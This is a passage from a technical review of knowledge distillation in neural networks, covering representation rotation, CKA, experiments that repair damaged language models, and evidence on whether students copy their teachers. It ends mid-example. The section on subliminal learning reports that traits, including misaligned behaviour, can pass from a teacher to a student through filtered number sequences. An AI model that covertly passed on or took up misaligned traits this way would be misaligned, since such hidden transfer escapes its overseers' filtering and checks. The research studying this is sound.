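Yang and Park's student networks copied their teacher's activations unit by unit, so later layers received them in the teacher's coordinates. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, argues that those coordinates are an accidental result of training. A second network can compute the same function with a rotated version of the teacher's representation, or have the teacher's representation and compute something quite different. On this view, a student learns its teacher's function by matching outputs, and a loss on the representation alone cannot transfer that function.

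### Rotating the representation and its reader

Take the simplest reader, a matrix $W$ that turns an activation vector $h$ into output scores $hW$. Let $Q$ be a rotation, or any other orthogonal matrix, so that $QQ^\top=I$. If we replace every $h$ by $hQ$ and the reader by $Q^\top W$, the outputs stay the same:

$$(hQ)(Q^\top W)=hW$$

The centred teacher of the CKA example shows what happens when only the representation turns. Suppose the reader scores "animal" by the first unit and "vehicle" by its negative, and $Q$ turns the activations by 90 degrees:

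$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | $h$ | Scores $hW$ | $hQ$ | $hQ$ with the old reader | $hQ$ with the turned reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, −1) | (2, −2) | (1, 2) | (1, −1) | (2, −2) |
| dog | (2, 1) | (2, −2) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 1) | (2, −2) |
| car | (−2, −1) | (−2, 2) | (1, −2) | (1, −1) | (−2, 2) |
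| truck | (−2, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−1, −2) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) |

If the features are rotated from $h$ to $hQ$ and the readout is left unchanged, the dog is classified as a vehicle and the car as an animal. Rotating the readout to match restores all four original scores. CKA between $h$ and $hQ$ is exactly 1 in both cases. The squared distance between them is 10 for every input, even when the two networks compute the same function.

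Han concludes from these numbers that a relational loss such as $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ is too loose, because it does not change when the representation rotates and the layers that read it are not adjusted to match, and that a direct distance between activations is too strict, because it penalizes a rotation even when those layers undo it. Rotating real activations from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a public language model with half a billion parameters, raised the squared distance to about 700,000 per input and left the CKA loss at zero. Output distillation has neither fault, because networks that compute the same function have the same outputs whatever internal coordinates they use.

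The cancellation is exact when the reader begins with a linear map. A transformer usually applies a normalization step before that map, with a learned gain for each unit, so a general rotation cancels only approximately. Sign flips and reorderings of the units still cancel exactly, according to Han, so a transformer's coordinates remain partly arbitrary.

This argument rules out transfer only where the loss leaves the orientation of the activations open and nothing afterwards fits the reader to that orientation. If someone trains a new linear reader on the rotated activations, the ridge-regression result from the opposing view applies, and the new reader makes the same predictions as one trained on the originals. A loss that is too strict can still pass on the function, because a student that keeps the teacher's reader and matches the teacher's activations exactly, in the same coordinates,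 must produce the teacher's outputs.

### Repairing a damaged language model

In most of the experiments, Han damages a language model and then repairs it, using the undamaged original as the teacher. In the most severe version, all 24 decoder layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B restart from random weights. The student keeps only the teacher's token embeddings, which in this model also serve as the output head. Han scores students by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and by agreement, the share of positions at which student and teacher rank the same next token first.

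| Loss | CKA with the teacher | Perplexity, as a multiple of the teacher's | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA only | 0.999 | about 3,000,000 | about 0 |
| Outputs only | 0.894 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 | 0.92 |

The CKA loss gave the student almost exactly the teacher's similarity structure but left it useless as a language model. Output distillation restored the function but left CKA at 0.894, which is low given that partly damaged students scored about 0.90 before any repair. The same pattern appeared when Han re-initialized only 40% of the middle layers. The CKA loss alone brought CKA to 0.998 but perplexity to 742 times the teacher's. Adding an output loss reduced perplexity to 1.01 times the teacher's, with 98% agreement.

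Training with the CKA loss alone failed, which fits the argument, but the design made failure close to inevitable, as it did when Bhattarai and colleagues trained a student on a geometric loss alone. The CKA loss neither pushes the randomly initialized layers toward the one orientation that works with the head nor trains the head to work with another.

One could test whether the representation itself had lost something essential by freezing the repaired layers and training a new output head on them. Because the student and teacher have the same width here, one could also fit a single rotation from the student's last activations to the teacher's and then apply the teacher's head. Han did neither. The closest check was on a two-layer toy network, where Han deliberately rotated the activations and then recovered the rotation. This confirms the algebra but does not establish whether the trained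 students at CKA 0.999 differed from their teacher only by a rotation or had also lost small features that CKA barely registers. Han responds to the possibility of lost features by arguing that every loss that ignores rotation must fail in the same way. That is true of the orientation problem, but it does not show that orientation was the only problem.

Another difference in the repair experiments was that the feature losses compared activations only at the last token of each passage, while the successful output loss compared predictions at every token. When Han restricted the output loss to the last token too, it failed in much the same way. The divergence at that token fell to 0.03 but stayed near 6 over the whole sequence, and perplexity remained more than 700 times the teacher's, about as bad as the 742 times under the CKA loss. Some of the output loss's advantage over the feature losses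 may therefore come from covering every token.

One of Han's controls could have answered part of this. It used the plain squared distance between activations, which does fix the orientation, and the student still had the teacher's head. If such a student closely matched the teacher's last layer at every token, its outputs would also have to be close to the teacher's. Han reports that this loss reached a CKA of 0.967, against 0.994 for the CKA loss, when all the middle layers were re-initialized and the outermost ones were left intact, but gives no perplexity for it.

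### Tied heads, untied heads and the choice of text

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the input embedding and the output head are tied, meaning they share one set of weights. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that Han used have separate heads. Han re-initialized 40% of the middle layers in each model and trained those layers with the CKA and output losses together. Some runs also trained the head, and some added text from a second domain. Each cell gives perplexity as a multiple of the teacher's, then agreement.

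| Student | Text like the training text | Text from the other domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, head frozen | 2.3, 0.87 | 88, 0.08 |
| Qwen 7B, head trained | 1.2, 0.94 | 211, 0.07 |
| Qwen 7B, head trained, both domains | 1.3, 0.94 | 1.4, 0.82 |
| Llama 8B, head trained | 1.00, 0.80 | 159, 0.12 |
| Llama 8B, head trained, both domains | 0.98, 0.87 | 1.10, 0.92 |

Han anticipates the objection that this is just the usual need to tune an output head to a new representation. Han replies that the rotation argument predicts when tuning is necessary, which a general rule about tuning heads does not. On Han's account, the head selects one orientation of the representation. Tied weights fix that orientation automatically, while a separate head has to learn it.

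The runs give this reply only limited support. Han damaged only decoder layers, so the frozen head in the 7B model was still the teacher's own, and it fixed an orientation just as firmly as a tied head would. The output loss also sends its gradient through a frozen head, so the layers below could adapt to it. The improvement from 2.3 to 1.2 may reflect the larger number of trainable weights. Llama has no frozen-head run for comparison. The reply also does not answer the more basic objection that nobody trained a head on features a student had acquired by matching alone.

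The effect of the training text is much clearer. Output distillation, too, copied the teacher only on the kind of input in the matching data. Without text from the second domain, even the students that had recovered on familiar text agreed with their teachers on only 7% to 12% of tokens in that domain. Adding such text raised agreement to 82% and 92%. It also mattered for the small model when all its decoder layers started from random weights. Perplexity on the second domain was about 10,000 times the teacher's without text from that domain, and about equal to the teacher's when that text was included.

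### A working student of a different width

A student that begins as a damaged copy of its teacher is an unusual student, and Han ran one experiment without the damage. The student was an intact, pretrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, 896 units wide. The teacher was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is 1,536 units wide, so feature matching used a learned projector at each matched layer. Training ran for 2,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with no loss on the actual next token. Perplexity on held-out articles was as follows, over three seeds:

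| Training of the student | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 21.15 |
| Feature matching | more than 1,000,000 in every run |
| Output distillation | 20.77 |
| Both | 20.94 |

Training on feature matching alone ruined a student that had worked well. Because the student worked beforehand, this result answers the objection about damaged copies, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the output head. The student's activations could change in any way the projector could follow, and the head received no gradient to adapt it to those changes. The result is a good reason never to train on a feature loss alone and then use the old head, but it is weak evidence of how much of the teacher's function the new activations contained.

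The last two rows are closer to normal practice. Adding feature matching to output distillation made perplexity slightly worse with every seed, by 0.16 on average. The benefit of output distillation was also small, under 2%, and some of it may come from training and testing on the same Wikipedia articles, since Han used no control target.

Han answers two further objections to this experiment. The first is that leaving out the ordinary next-token loss is extreme. Han left it out so that any ability in the student would have to come from distillation, and output distillation did work under the same conditions. The second is that the projector may have trained badly. Han therefore built a miniature version with two tiny transformers and recalculated the best linear projector at every step. Feature matching still gave only 3% agreement with the teacher, compared with 21% for output distillation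 and 23% for output distillation with the projector. (Han's text gives the effect of adding the projector as −0.001, which does not match these figures, though the difference is within the noise either way.) This rules out a poorly trained projector as the cause of the low agreement in the miniature version, but the head was still as unadapted as before.

A separate experiment by Han supports a larger role for representations. Han perturbed copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B to varying degrees and grafted blocks of their layers into a fresh copy. Of 135 grafts, 64% succeeded, meaning that perplexity stayed below twice the original. The quality of a graft correlated at 0.59 with CKA at the point where the block met the later layers, and at −0.76 with the distance remaining there after the best rotation. Because the later layers were fixed and already shared the block's coordinates, a closer representation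 did mean a closer function. Even so, grafts at layers 20 and 21 of 24 failed with CKA close to 1.00. Han attributes this to the last layers, which turn small mismatches into large changes in the output.

Han also uses "capability" narrowly, to mean whatever can be computed from next-token predictions. In another experiment with the same pair of models and a damaged student, output distillation brought the student's agreement with the teacher to about 98% on given text. But when the student wrote freely, it drifted from the teacher, tended to repeat itself and invented details. So a close match on single predictions did not reproduce the teacher's behaviour over a whole passage.

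The paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its comparisons rest on a few seeds and one or two pairs of models. The rotation argument does not depend on those comparisons, since anyone can check the algebra. The experiments add evidence that the problem is severe in practice when the reader is not trained, but they do not establish that matched features lack the teacher's function.

### Traits in unrelated outputs

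Separate evidence supports the claim that outputs carry the function. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can pass on traits through outputs unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In their main experiment, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, although the researchers had filtered out any references to the trait. Misaligned behaviour could pass through such data too. According to Nature Asia, the researchers considered the mechanism unclear and the traits they chose, such as favourite animals and trees, simplistic.

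Their smallest demonstration uses MNIST digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on the digits with a loss that leaves out the extra outputs, so those change only because the layers below them change. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) replicated this with three extra outputs and 100 seeds. The students classified 55% of the test digits correctly on average, where guessing gives about 10%, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

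Cloud and colleagues gave a theorem for the case in which teacher and student share their initial weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a version of it for this MNIST network, and the core takes only a few lines. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared weights, and let the teacher take one small gradient step on its own loss, $\Delta_T=-\eta\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. Let $J$ hold the derivatives of the matched outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, and one gradient step on the squared difference moves the student by

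$$\Delta_S=\alpha J^\top J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T^\top\Delta_S=\alpha\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0$$

for some positive step size $\alpha$. The student's step cannot point away from the teacher's. Unless the matched outputs failed to register the teacher's change at all, it has a positive component in the same direction, and to first order it lowers the teacher's loss. The matched inputs can be anything, including noise. But the two networks must start together. Otherwise the difference between them consists mostly of the gap between their starting weights, and a step towards the teacher need not be a step in the direction in which the teacher learned.

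The theorem covers one step, and real distillation takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as local, with no guarantee of alignment once the teacher has moved far from its starting point. Kitkana and Arora found that later in training, a very weak but persistent alignment was enough to teach digit recognition. The gradient of the student's loss pointed partly along the gradient for digit classification on 78% of steps, though the average cosine between them was only 0.0075. When they removed the shared component at each step, accuracy fell to 10%, even though the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before.

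The MNIST result makes it hard to separate outputs sharply from features. The student's digit head receives no gradient from the extra outputs, so it keeps its random initial weights. The student can recognize digits because the layers below that head have changed. Li and colleagues likewise trace the transfer entirely to the shared layers. Matching outputs passed on the function by changing the representation, and the untrained head could use the new representation because both networks had inherited the same coordinates. Han's feature-only students lacked this fit between representation and head.

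### What the student learns from the numbers

In language models, too, the numbers seem to act on the student's representation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to a steering vector, a fixed direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The paper compares the average shift that the teacher's instruction ("You love cats") causes in the teacher's activations with the average shift that training on the numbers causes in the student's. The two shifts became increasingly aligned during training. For students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction, the cosine similarity stayed near 0.1.

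They then intervened on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost all of the effect on the student disappeared, even though the instruction was still in place. When they added the direction to the teacher instead of giving it the instruction, students still acquired the trait. Resetting the student's activations along its own learned direction removed more than half of the trait. The account also explains why some preferences do not transfer. For four of 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, adding the teacher's vector did not change the model's stated favourite, and no student picked up those preferences.

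A later check in a model that handles both images and text supports the same conclusion. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.63 between the constant shift in 30 students and the shift caused by their teachers' instructions. The students moved only 26% of the way along the teacher's direction.

Other parts of the account are in dispute. Blank and colleagues found that the effect required both an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the update for each weight, and low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only small additions to the weight matrices. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, Tang, Anand and Paulo produced the effect with plain gradient descent on all the weights, at a much higher learning rate. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the effect as noisy, highly dependent on context and present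 in only some open-weight models.

### Transfer without shared initial weights

Several explanations treat a shared initialization as necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network that scrambles a preference into a pattern of numbers, which only a student with the same random structure could trace back. Li and colleagues also call a shared initialization a strict prerequisite in their setting.

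Tang and colleagues tested this with small language models that differ in known ways. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on the teachers' filtered numbers, and trained control students on numbers from models without the preference. They counted the students that were more likely than every control to name the animal. The last column gives the median gain over the matched control, in percentage points, for those students only, so it overstates the typical gain.

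| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
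| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All these counts were far above chance, so a shared initialization is not necessary. It still makes a large difference in Pythia, where the median gain falls from 35 points to less than one when initial weights and data order both change. The strongest results between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that had made the students worse at language in general.

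Some of the transfer between different models may need no hidden code. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the frequencies with which the teacher had used them. For transfer within a single model, these artificial sequences retained 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo, so a student can learn part of the preference from which numbers are common. When students trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities instead, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, but those probabilities include the animal's own name. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing the animal names from the loss eliminated almost all the transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, though some transfer remained within a single model.

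The outputs can also contain more than the student learns from them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that, in theory, a large enough set of the teacher's responses identifies its instruction. If $s^*$ is the true instruction and $s$ is any candidate, the expected loss on the responses is

$$\mathcal L(s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\bigr)$$

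which is smallest at $s=s^*$ and, under mild conditions, nowhere else. Their search method looks for an instruction that makes the numbers most predictable. On data from four animal preferences, 18 of 20 searches returned an instruction that named the right animal. The method also recovered the trait from some datasets that had failed to change a student. Training only the student's token embeddings, or adding meaningless tokens to its instruction, then made some of those students acquire the preference after all.

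This bears on Yang and Park's null result for output distillation, in which students trained on the teacher's next-character probabilities did not gain its ability to generalize. The probabilities may have lacked the relevant information, or ordinary training may have failed to extract it. Hu and colleagues' failed students failed for the second reason. Han's theory is consistent with this, because it identifies outputs as the right target but does not guarantee that a student will match them from finite data. Students in ordinary output distillation often fall short of agreeing with their teachers.

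## The view that students improve without copying the teacher

In self-distillation, where the student and teacher have the same architecture, students are often more accurate than their teachers, which a perfect copy could not be. One explanation is that distillation mainly changes how the student trains. The teacher's probabilities are softer than the labels, and training on soft targets may stop a network from fitting noise, as other regularizers do. On this view, a student's higher accuracy is not evidence that it has learned the teacher's function. Most of the evidence for this view comes from output distillation, where copying should be easiest because the loss targets the outputs directly.

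### Students that could match their teachers but do not

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distilled a ResNet-56, an image network with 56 layers, into a student of the same design on CIFAR-100. The student trained on the teacher's probabilities without labels, so the loss rewarded only agreement with the teacher. With little distillation data, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As they added synthetic images from a generative network, the student agreed with the teacher more often on test images, though still less than 80% of the time, and its test accuracy fell toward the teacher's.

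When the teacher was a better model, an average of three ResNet-56 networks, more matching data improved the student's agreement with it and slightly improved the student's accuracy. But expanding the ensemble beyond four networks barely improved the student's accuracy, although agreement kept rising.

Stanton and colleagues tested how much of that agreement came from copying by using the same procedure to distill another student from an unrelated teacher. Such students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

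### Capacity, data or optimization

Stanton and colleagues tested three explanations for why a student might fail to match its teacher: the student is too small, the matching data do not determine the teacher's function, or training does not find the right weights. Lack of capacity cannot explain the mismatch in self-distillation, because the student could use the teacher's own weights. With ensemble teachers, doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two to three percentage points. Students also failed to match their teachers fully with a different image architecture, on ImageNet, and on a text task, where the student agreed with its teacher on 86% of film reviews.

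Adding data made the student match its teacher closely in one easy case. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 MNIST digits, and an identical student matched over 99% of its predictions once the distillation data included hundreds of thousands of handwritten characters. No student came close to this on CIFAR-100. The best of many image augmentations, which blended pairs of images, gave 86% agreement with a five-network ensemble, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature.

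Stanton and colleagues also considered whether students were being distilled on the wrong images. A teacher is unusually confident on its own training images, so its outputs on them might not reflect how it behaves on other images. To test this, they split the training set in half, trained the teacher on one half, and distilled students on that half, the other half, or both. The student distilled only on the other half agreed with the teacher more than the student distilled on the teacher's half, but was less accurate. The highest agreement in the experiment was still only about 85%.

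The evidence was much stronger for the remaining explanation, optimization. Students often failed to match the teacher even on the data used for distillation. With rotations, vertical flips and colour changes combined, a self-distilled student agreed with its teacher on only about 60% of the altered training images. Yet this combination produced better agreement on test images than some milder alterations on which the student had matched the teacher more closely. A student needs varied examples to identify the teacher's function, but these are harder to fit.

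They used a smaller ResNet-20 to study the optimization problem alone, and changed its normalization layers so that identical weights always gave identical outputs. The student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Switching to the Adam optimizer reduced agreement. They then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Training still ended in a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture or less, but it reached nearly 100% agreement when they made up 37.5%. So the student could match its teacher, but ordinary training from a random start did not find the weights that did so.

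Starting the student from the teacher's *initial* weights did not increase their agreement on test images, which was 77.1%, against 77.2% from an unrelated start. A shared start mattered in the subliminal-learning experiments on MNIST because the student there received no signal about the digit classes. In ordinary distillation, the student learns the classes from the teacher's outputs whatever its initial weights. CKA between the ResNet-20 students and their teachers was between 0.89 and 0.95 at the three stages measured, even though they disagreed on almost a quarter of the test images.

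### Students that exaggerate

Students deviate from their teachers systematically. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared the probabilities that the teacher and student gave to the teacher's chosen class on each input, across more than 20 combinations of datasets and architectures. In the image tasks, the student was usually even less confident than the teacher on inputs where the teacher was unsure. In most of the language tasks, the student was even more confident than the teacher on inputs where the teacher was confident. The pattern appeared even in self-distillation, where the student has the same capacity as the teacher, and on the training data, where the student was trained to match the teacher.

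Their explanation starts from a property of gradient descent in linear regression. The inputs divide the training targets into independent patterns, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$, and training learns patterns with large eigenvalues faster. If the teacher trains for time $T$ and the student then trains on the teacher's predictions for time $t$, the fractions of a pattern that they learn are

$$\text{teacher: }\;1-e^{-\lambda T},\qquad \text{student: }\;(1-e^{-\lambda t})(1-e^{-\lambda T})$$

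The teacher learns only part of each pattern, and the student learns only part of what the teacher learned. Suppose two patterns have eigenvalues 3 and 0.5, and both networks train for one unit of time. The teacher learns 95% of the first pattern and 39% of the second, and the student learns 90% and 15%. The student is more biased toward the first pattern than a less-trained teacher would be, since the teacher had already learned 32% of the second pattern when it had learned 90% of the first. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the student always has this stronger bias toward patterns with large eigenvalues. In small neural networks trained on digits, they found the same bias in almost all the pairs of directions they sampled.

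Neglecting the small patterns helps when those patterns are mostly noise. In one test, some CIFAR-100 training images were given wrong labels. The teacher was already less confident on many of these images, and the student was less confident still. The student gained 3% in accuracy over the teacher, which had the same architecture. It had filtered out more of the wrong labels, which also made its probabilities differ from the teacher's.

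The filtering harms the student if the teacher has not yet learned something useful. In one comparison, a ResNet-56 student gained accuracy with a teacher that classified every CIFAR-100 training image correctly, but lost accuracy with a teacher that classified only half of them correctly. Switching from distillation to the true labels midway through training helped the student with the imperfect teacher and hurt the student with the perfect one. This may also explain why self-distillation can lower accuracy on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 classifies only 78% of its training images correctly.

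In this account, the student learns the teacher's dominant patterns and weakens the rest, rather than finding its own solution. It still inherits part of the teacher's function, so the teacher has a larger role than the phrase "improving without copying" suggests. The theory covers only distillation from outputs. Nagarajan and colleagues leave distillation from intermediate layers to future work, and a feature loss need not have the same bias.

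### When data are scarce

If soft targets were the whole benefit of distillation, the teacher would be unnecessary, because label smoothing also produces them. It takes some probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over the others. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) compared label smoothing with distillation while varying how much of the training set the student saw. The teacher had trained on the whole set, and every student had the teacher's architecture. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 in percent, with gains in percentage points.

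| Share of the data | Labels only | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4 | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4 | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2 | +0.5 | +16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7 | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4 | +0.5 | +2.1 |

Label smoothing never added more than 0.6 points. Lanzillotta and colleagues took its settings from earlier work. Better settings might add a little more, but they would hardly close a gap of 25 points. Keeping only the teacher's top choice for each image, without its other probabilities, also reduced the gains. A student trained on a tenth of the images evidently learned a great deal from a teacher trained on all of them. These results rule out evenly softened labels as the main explanation when data are scarce, but they don't rule out the kind of filtering that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, because that filtering works through the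 teacher's own predictions.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that fidelity and accuracy rose together. They measured how much more often the distilled student agreed with the teacher than a student trained on labels did. This difference correlated strongly with the gain in accuracy across datasets and data sizes. They present this as revising Stanton and colleagues' conclusion, though agreement never reached 100%.

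The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The student in Stanton and colleagues' self-distillation experiment was already better than its teacher, so moving towards the teacher lowered its accuracy. A student trained on 10% of CIFAR-100 scores 35% on its own, while its teacher scores about 74%, so it has much to gain by moving closer. The teacher in the ensemble experiment was also better than its student, so that result fits the same pattern. But when a poor student learns more correct answers, it will almost inevitably agree more with a good teacher. The correlation therefore cannot show whether the student copied the teacher's particular function or just learned the task from it.

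### Language models

In language models, closer agreement with the teacher has not reliably meant better performance. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with three output-based methods and tested them on 19 reasoning and instruction tasks. The smallest students scored around 10 percentage points higher on mathematics than with ordinary fine-tuning. On all six mathematics tests, students tended to perform worse the more often their final answers matched the teacher's, though the correlation was significant on only two ($-0.63$ and $-0.37$). On eight tests of common sense, there was no significant correlation.

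They also compared the written reasoning using BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. Distillation made the students' reasoning more like the teacher's than fine-tuning did, but this similarity did not predict performance. Its correlations with performance on the mathematics tests ranged from $-0.25$ to 0.01. BLEU can miss a shared method that is worded differently, but a second measure based on sentence meaning gave nearly the same ranking. Each correlation also pools students of different sizes, so it does not show what would happen if a particular student copied its teacher more closely.

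These measures differ from the one Lanzillotta and colleagues used, which subtracts the agreement of a student trained on labels. Raw agreement mixes any effect of distillation with whatever the student already had in common with its teacher. The teachers and tasks also differ, so the mathematics results do not directly contradict the image results, but they do show that high performance does not indicate close imitation in this setting.

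Stronger evidence against simple copying comes from teachers that are worse than their students. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of educational web text, using a loss that combined next-token prediction with output distillation from one of 24 teachers. Without distillation, the same student had an average perplexity of 15.7 on 11 collections of other texts, including code, news and legal documents. The last two columns show how much distillation improved perplexity, with negative numbers where it made perplexity worse.

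| Teacher: parameters, training tokens | Teacher's own perplexity on other texts | Familiar text | Other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion, 10 billion | 39.8 | −2.9% | −3.2% |
| 0.7 billion, 50 billion | 20.6 | −0.3% | +1.6% |
| 1.7 billion, 50 billion | 15.6 | +1.0% | +3.5% |
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion | 12.8 | +3.3% | +7.6% |
| 8 billion, 100 billion | 10.6 | +4.2% | +8.9% |
| 8 billion, 300 billion | 10.1 | +4.0% | +7.2% |

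The second teacher was clearly worse than the student, yet it improved the student on unfamiliar texts. This small teacher also lowered the perplexity of an 8-billion-parameter student on those texts by 1.4%, while raising it by 3.2% on familiar text. Becoming more like such a teacher overall would have made the student worse. One would expect this pattern from a regularizer, with a slightly poorer fit to the training distribution and better results elsewhere.

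However, a weak teacher may still have useful knowledge that its student lacks, and Lu and Liu interpret the result as a transfer of that knowledge. They did not measure agreement between student and teacher or replace the teacher with a neutral soft target, so their main results do not show which reading is correct. They also chose the best of six loss weights separately for each kind of evaluation, which could inflate gains of one or two percent. The weakest teachers harmed their students even at the lowest distillation weight tested, so the content of the teacher's outputs mattered.

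### Teacher-like features from outputs alone

If distillation only regularized the student, there would be little reason for the student's internal features to resemble the teacher's. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared features in two ways. The first was the normalized inner product of corresponding units in the teacher's and student's last hidden layers, which averaged 0.40 to 0.49 for distilled ResNet-18 students and 0.51 to 0.52 for students trained on labels. By this measure, distillation did not make the students' features more like the teacher's, and starting from the teacher's initial weights made no clear difference.

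The second comparison used CKA, which ignores the order and orientation of units. By this measure, distilled image classifiers were closer to their teacher than label-trained ones were, especially when data were scarce. Distilled students were also more similar to one another than to networks trained on labels. The two results are compatible because, as in Han's rotation argument, the students had come to arrange inputs more like the teacher without using the same coordinates. In language models, however, CKA with the teacher was often lower after distillation than after ordinary training, so the effect may be specific to image classification.

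Matching outputs does not guarantee even this much. If a head $W$ turns the features $\phi(x)$ into logits, identical logits in the two networks fix only the products

$$\phi(x)^\top W^\top W\,\phi(x')$$

The plain similarities $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ also have to match only if further conditions hold, for instance if both heads are orthogonal. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that trained classifiers come close to meeting such conditions, because features of the same class cluster around a common centre and line up with the head's weights. They leave this explanation untested.

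The features were better as well as more similar. When Lanzillotta and colleagues replaced the students' output heads with new ones fitted on the full dataset, the distilled students kept their advantage over label-trained students. The benefit was therefore at least partly in the representation, even though no loss term applied to it directly.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, compared the features used by students, teachers and undistilled networks. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 labels, 20 more with output distillation, and 20 much deeper ResNet-152 teachers. They took the 50 main directions of variation in each network's penultimate layer, grouped directions that responded similarly across networks, and recorded which groups were active on each image. Students shared 170 groups with teachers, while undistilled networks shared 96. About 71 groups were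 active per image in the undistilled networks, 60 in the students and 59 in the teachers.

These numbers suggest that students adopt the teacher's way of using features, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they copy little. Kang and Kim also describe the effect as regularization, since the students dropped many features that were active on only a few images, and both descriptions can be true. Their counts pool all the networks of each kind, so they show that students resemble teachers in general but don't show that a student resembles its own teacher more than another. Any method that suppresses rare features might produce some of the same overlap, and Kang and Kim did not test such a method in this analysis.

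### Teachers with nothing to teach

An untrained teacher would separate the two explanations, because it has no knowledge of the task to pass on. Lanzillotta and colleagues cite *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (Sarnthein et al., 2023) as evidence that the benefit cannot come only from the class similarities in a teacher's outputs, since distillation can help even when those similarities are random. Any gain from an untrained teacher must come from the training process, but this does not establish how much of the gain from a trained teacher also comes from that process.

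Other controls remove only part of the teacher's information. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which distillation still helped when researchers smoothed out the teacher's probabilities for all the incorrect classes. Kang and Kim used no external teacher. Their soft targets were the network's own pattern of confusions between classes, which they updated during training. This beat two other forms of self-distillation by 1.2% on CIFAR-100. The confusions of an undistilled network correlated at 0.85 with the teacher's average probabilities for the incorrect classes, which means that much of the teacher's information about which classes look alike was available without the teacher.

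A badly corrupted teacher, however, can do serious damage. When Ramesh and colleagues added random noise to a 3-billion-parameter teacher's logits, moderate noise harmed its students only slightly, but heavy noise cut one student's mathematics score from 55.9% to 5.9%. That student was sensitive to what the teacher's outputs contained. But heavy noise also replaces right answers with wrong ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much a neutral target would help.

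The closest equivalent for representation matching is Yang and Park's control in Pythia, in which students matched their own original activations. That control accounted for most of the gain at layer 16 but not at deeper layers, so the balance between regularization and inheritance can vary by layer, even within one pair of networks.

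## When a matched representation determines what a network does

In one of Han's repair experiments, a student reached a CKA of 0.999 with its teacher and still could not predict text. Its output head may have been unable to use the student's coordinates, or the student may have lost small features. A high similarity score does not distinguish these two cases. Training a new output head would fix a coordinate mismatch, but nothing trained on the student's representation could recover lost features.

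### A lost feature

Suppose every input has two independent properties, $a$ and $b$, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. A layer of the teacher has two units with activations $(10a, b)$, and the teacher's decision is the sign of $b$. The student's activations are $(10a, 0)$. Over $n$ inputs in which all four combinations are equally common, the products in the CKA formula are

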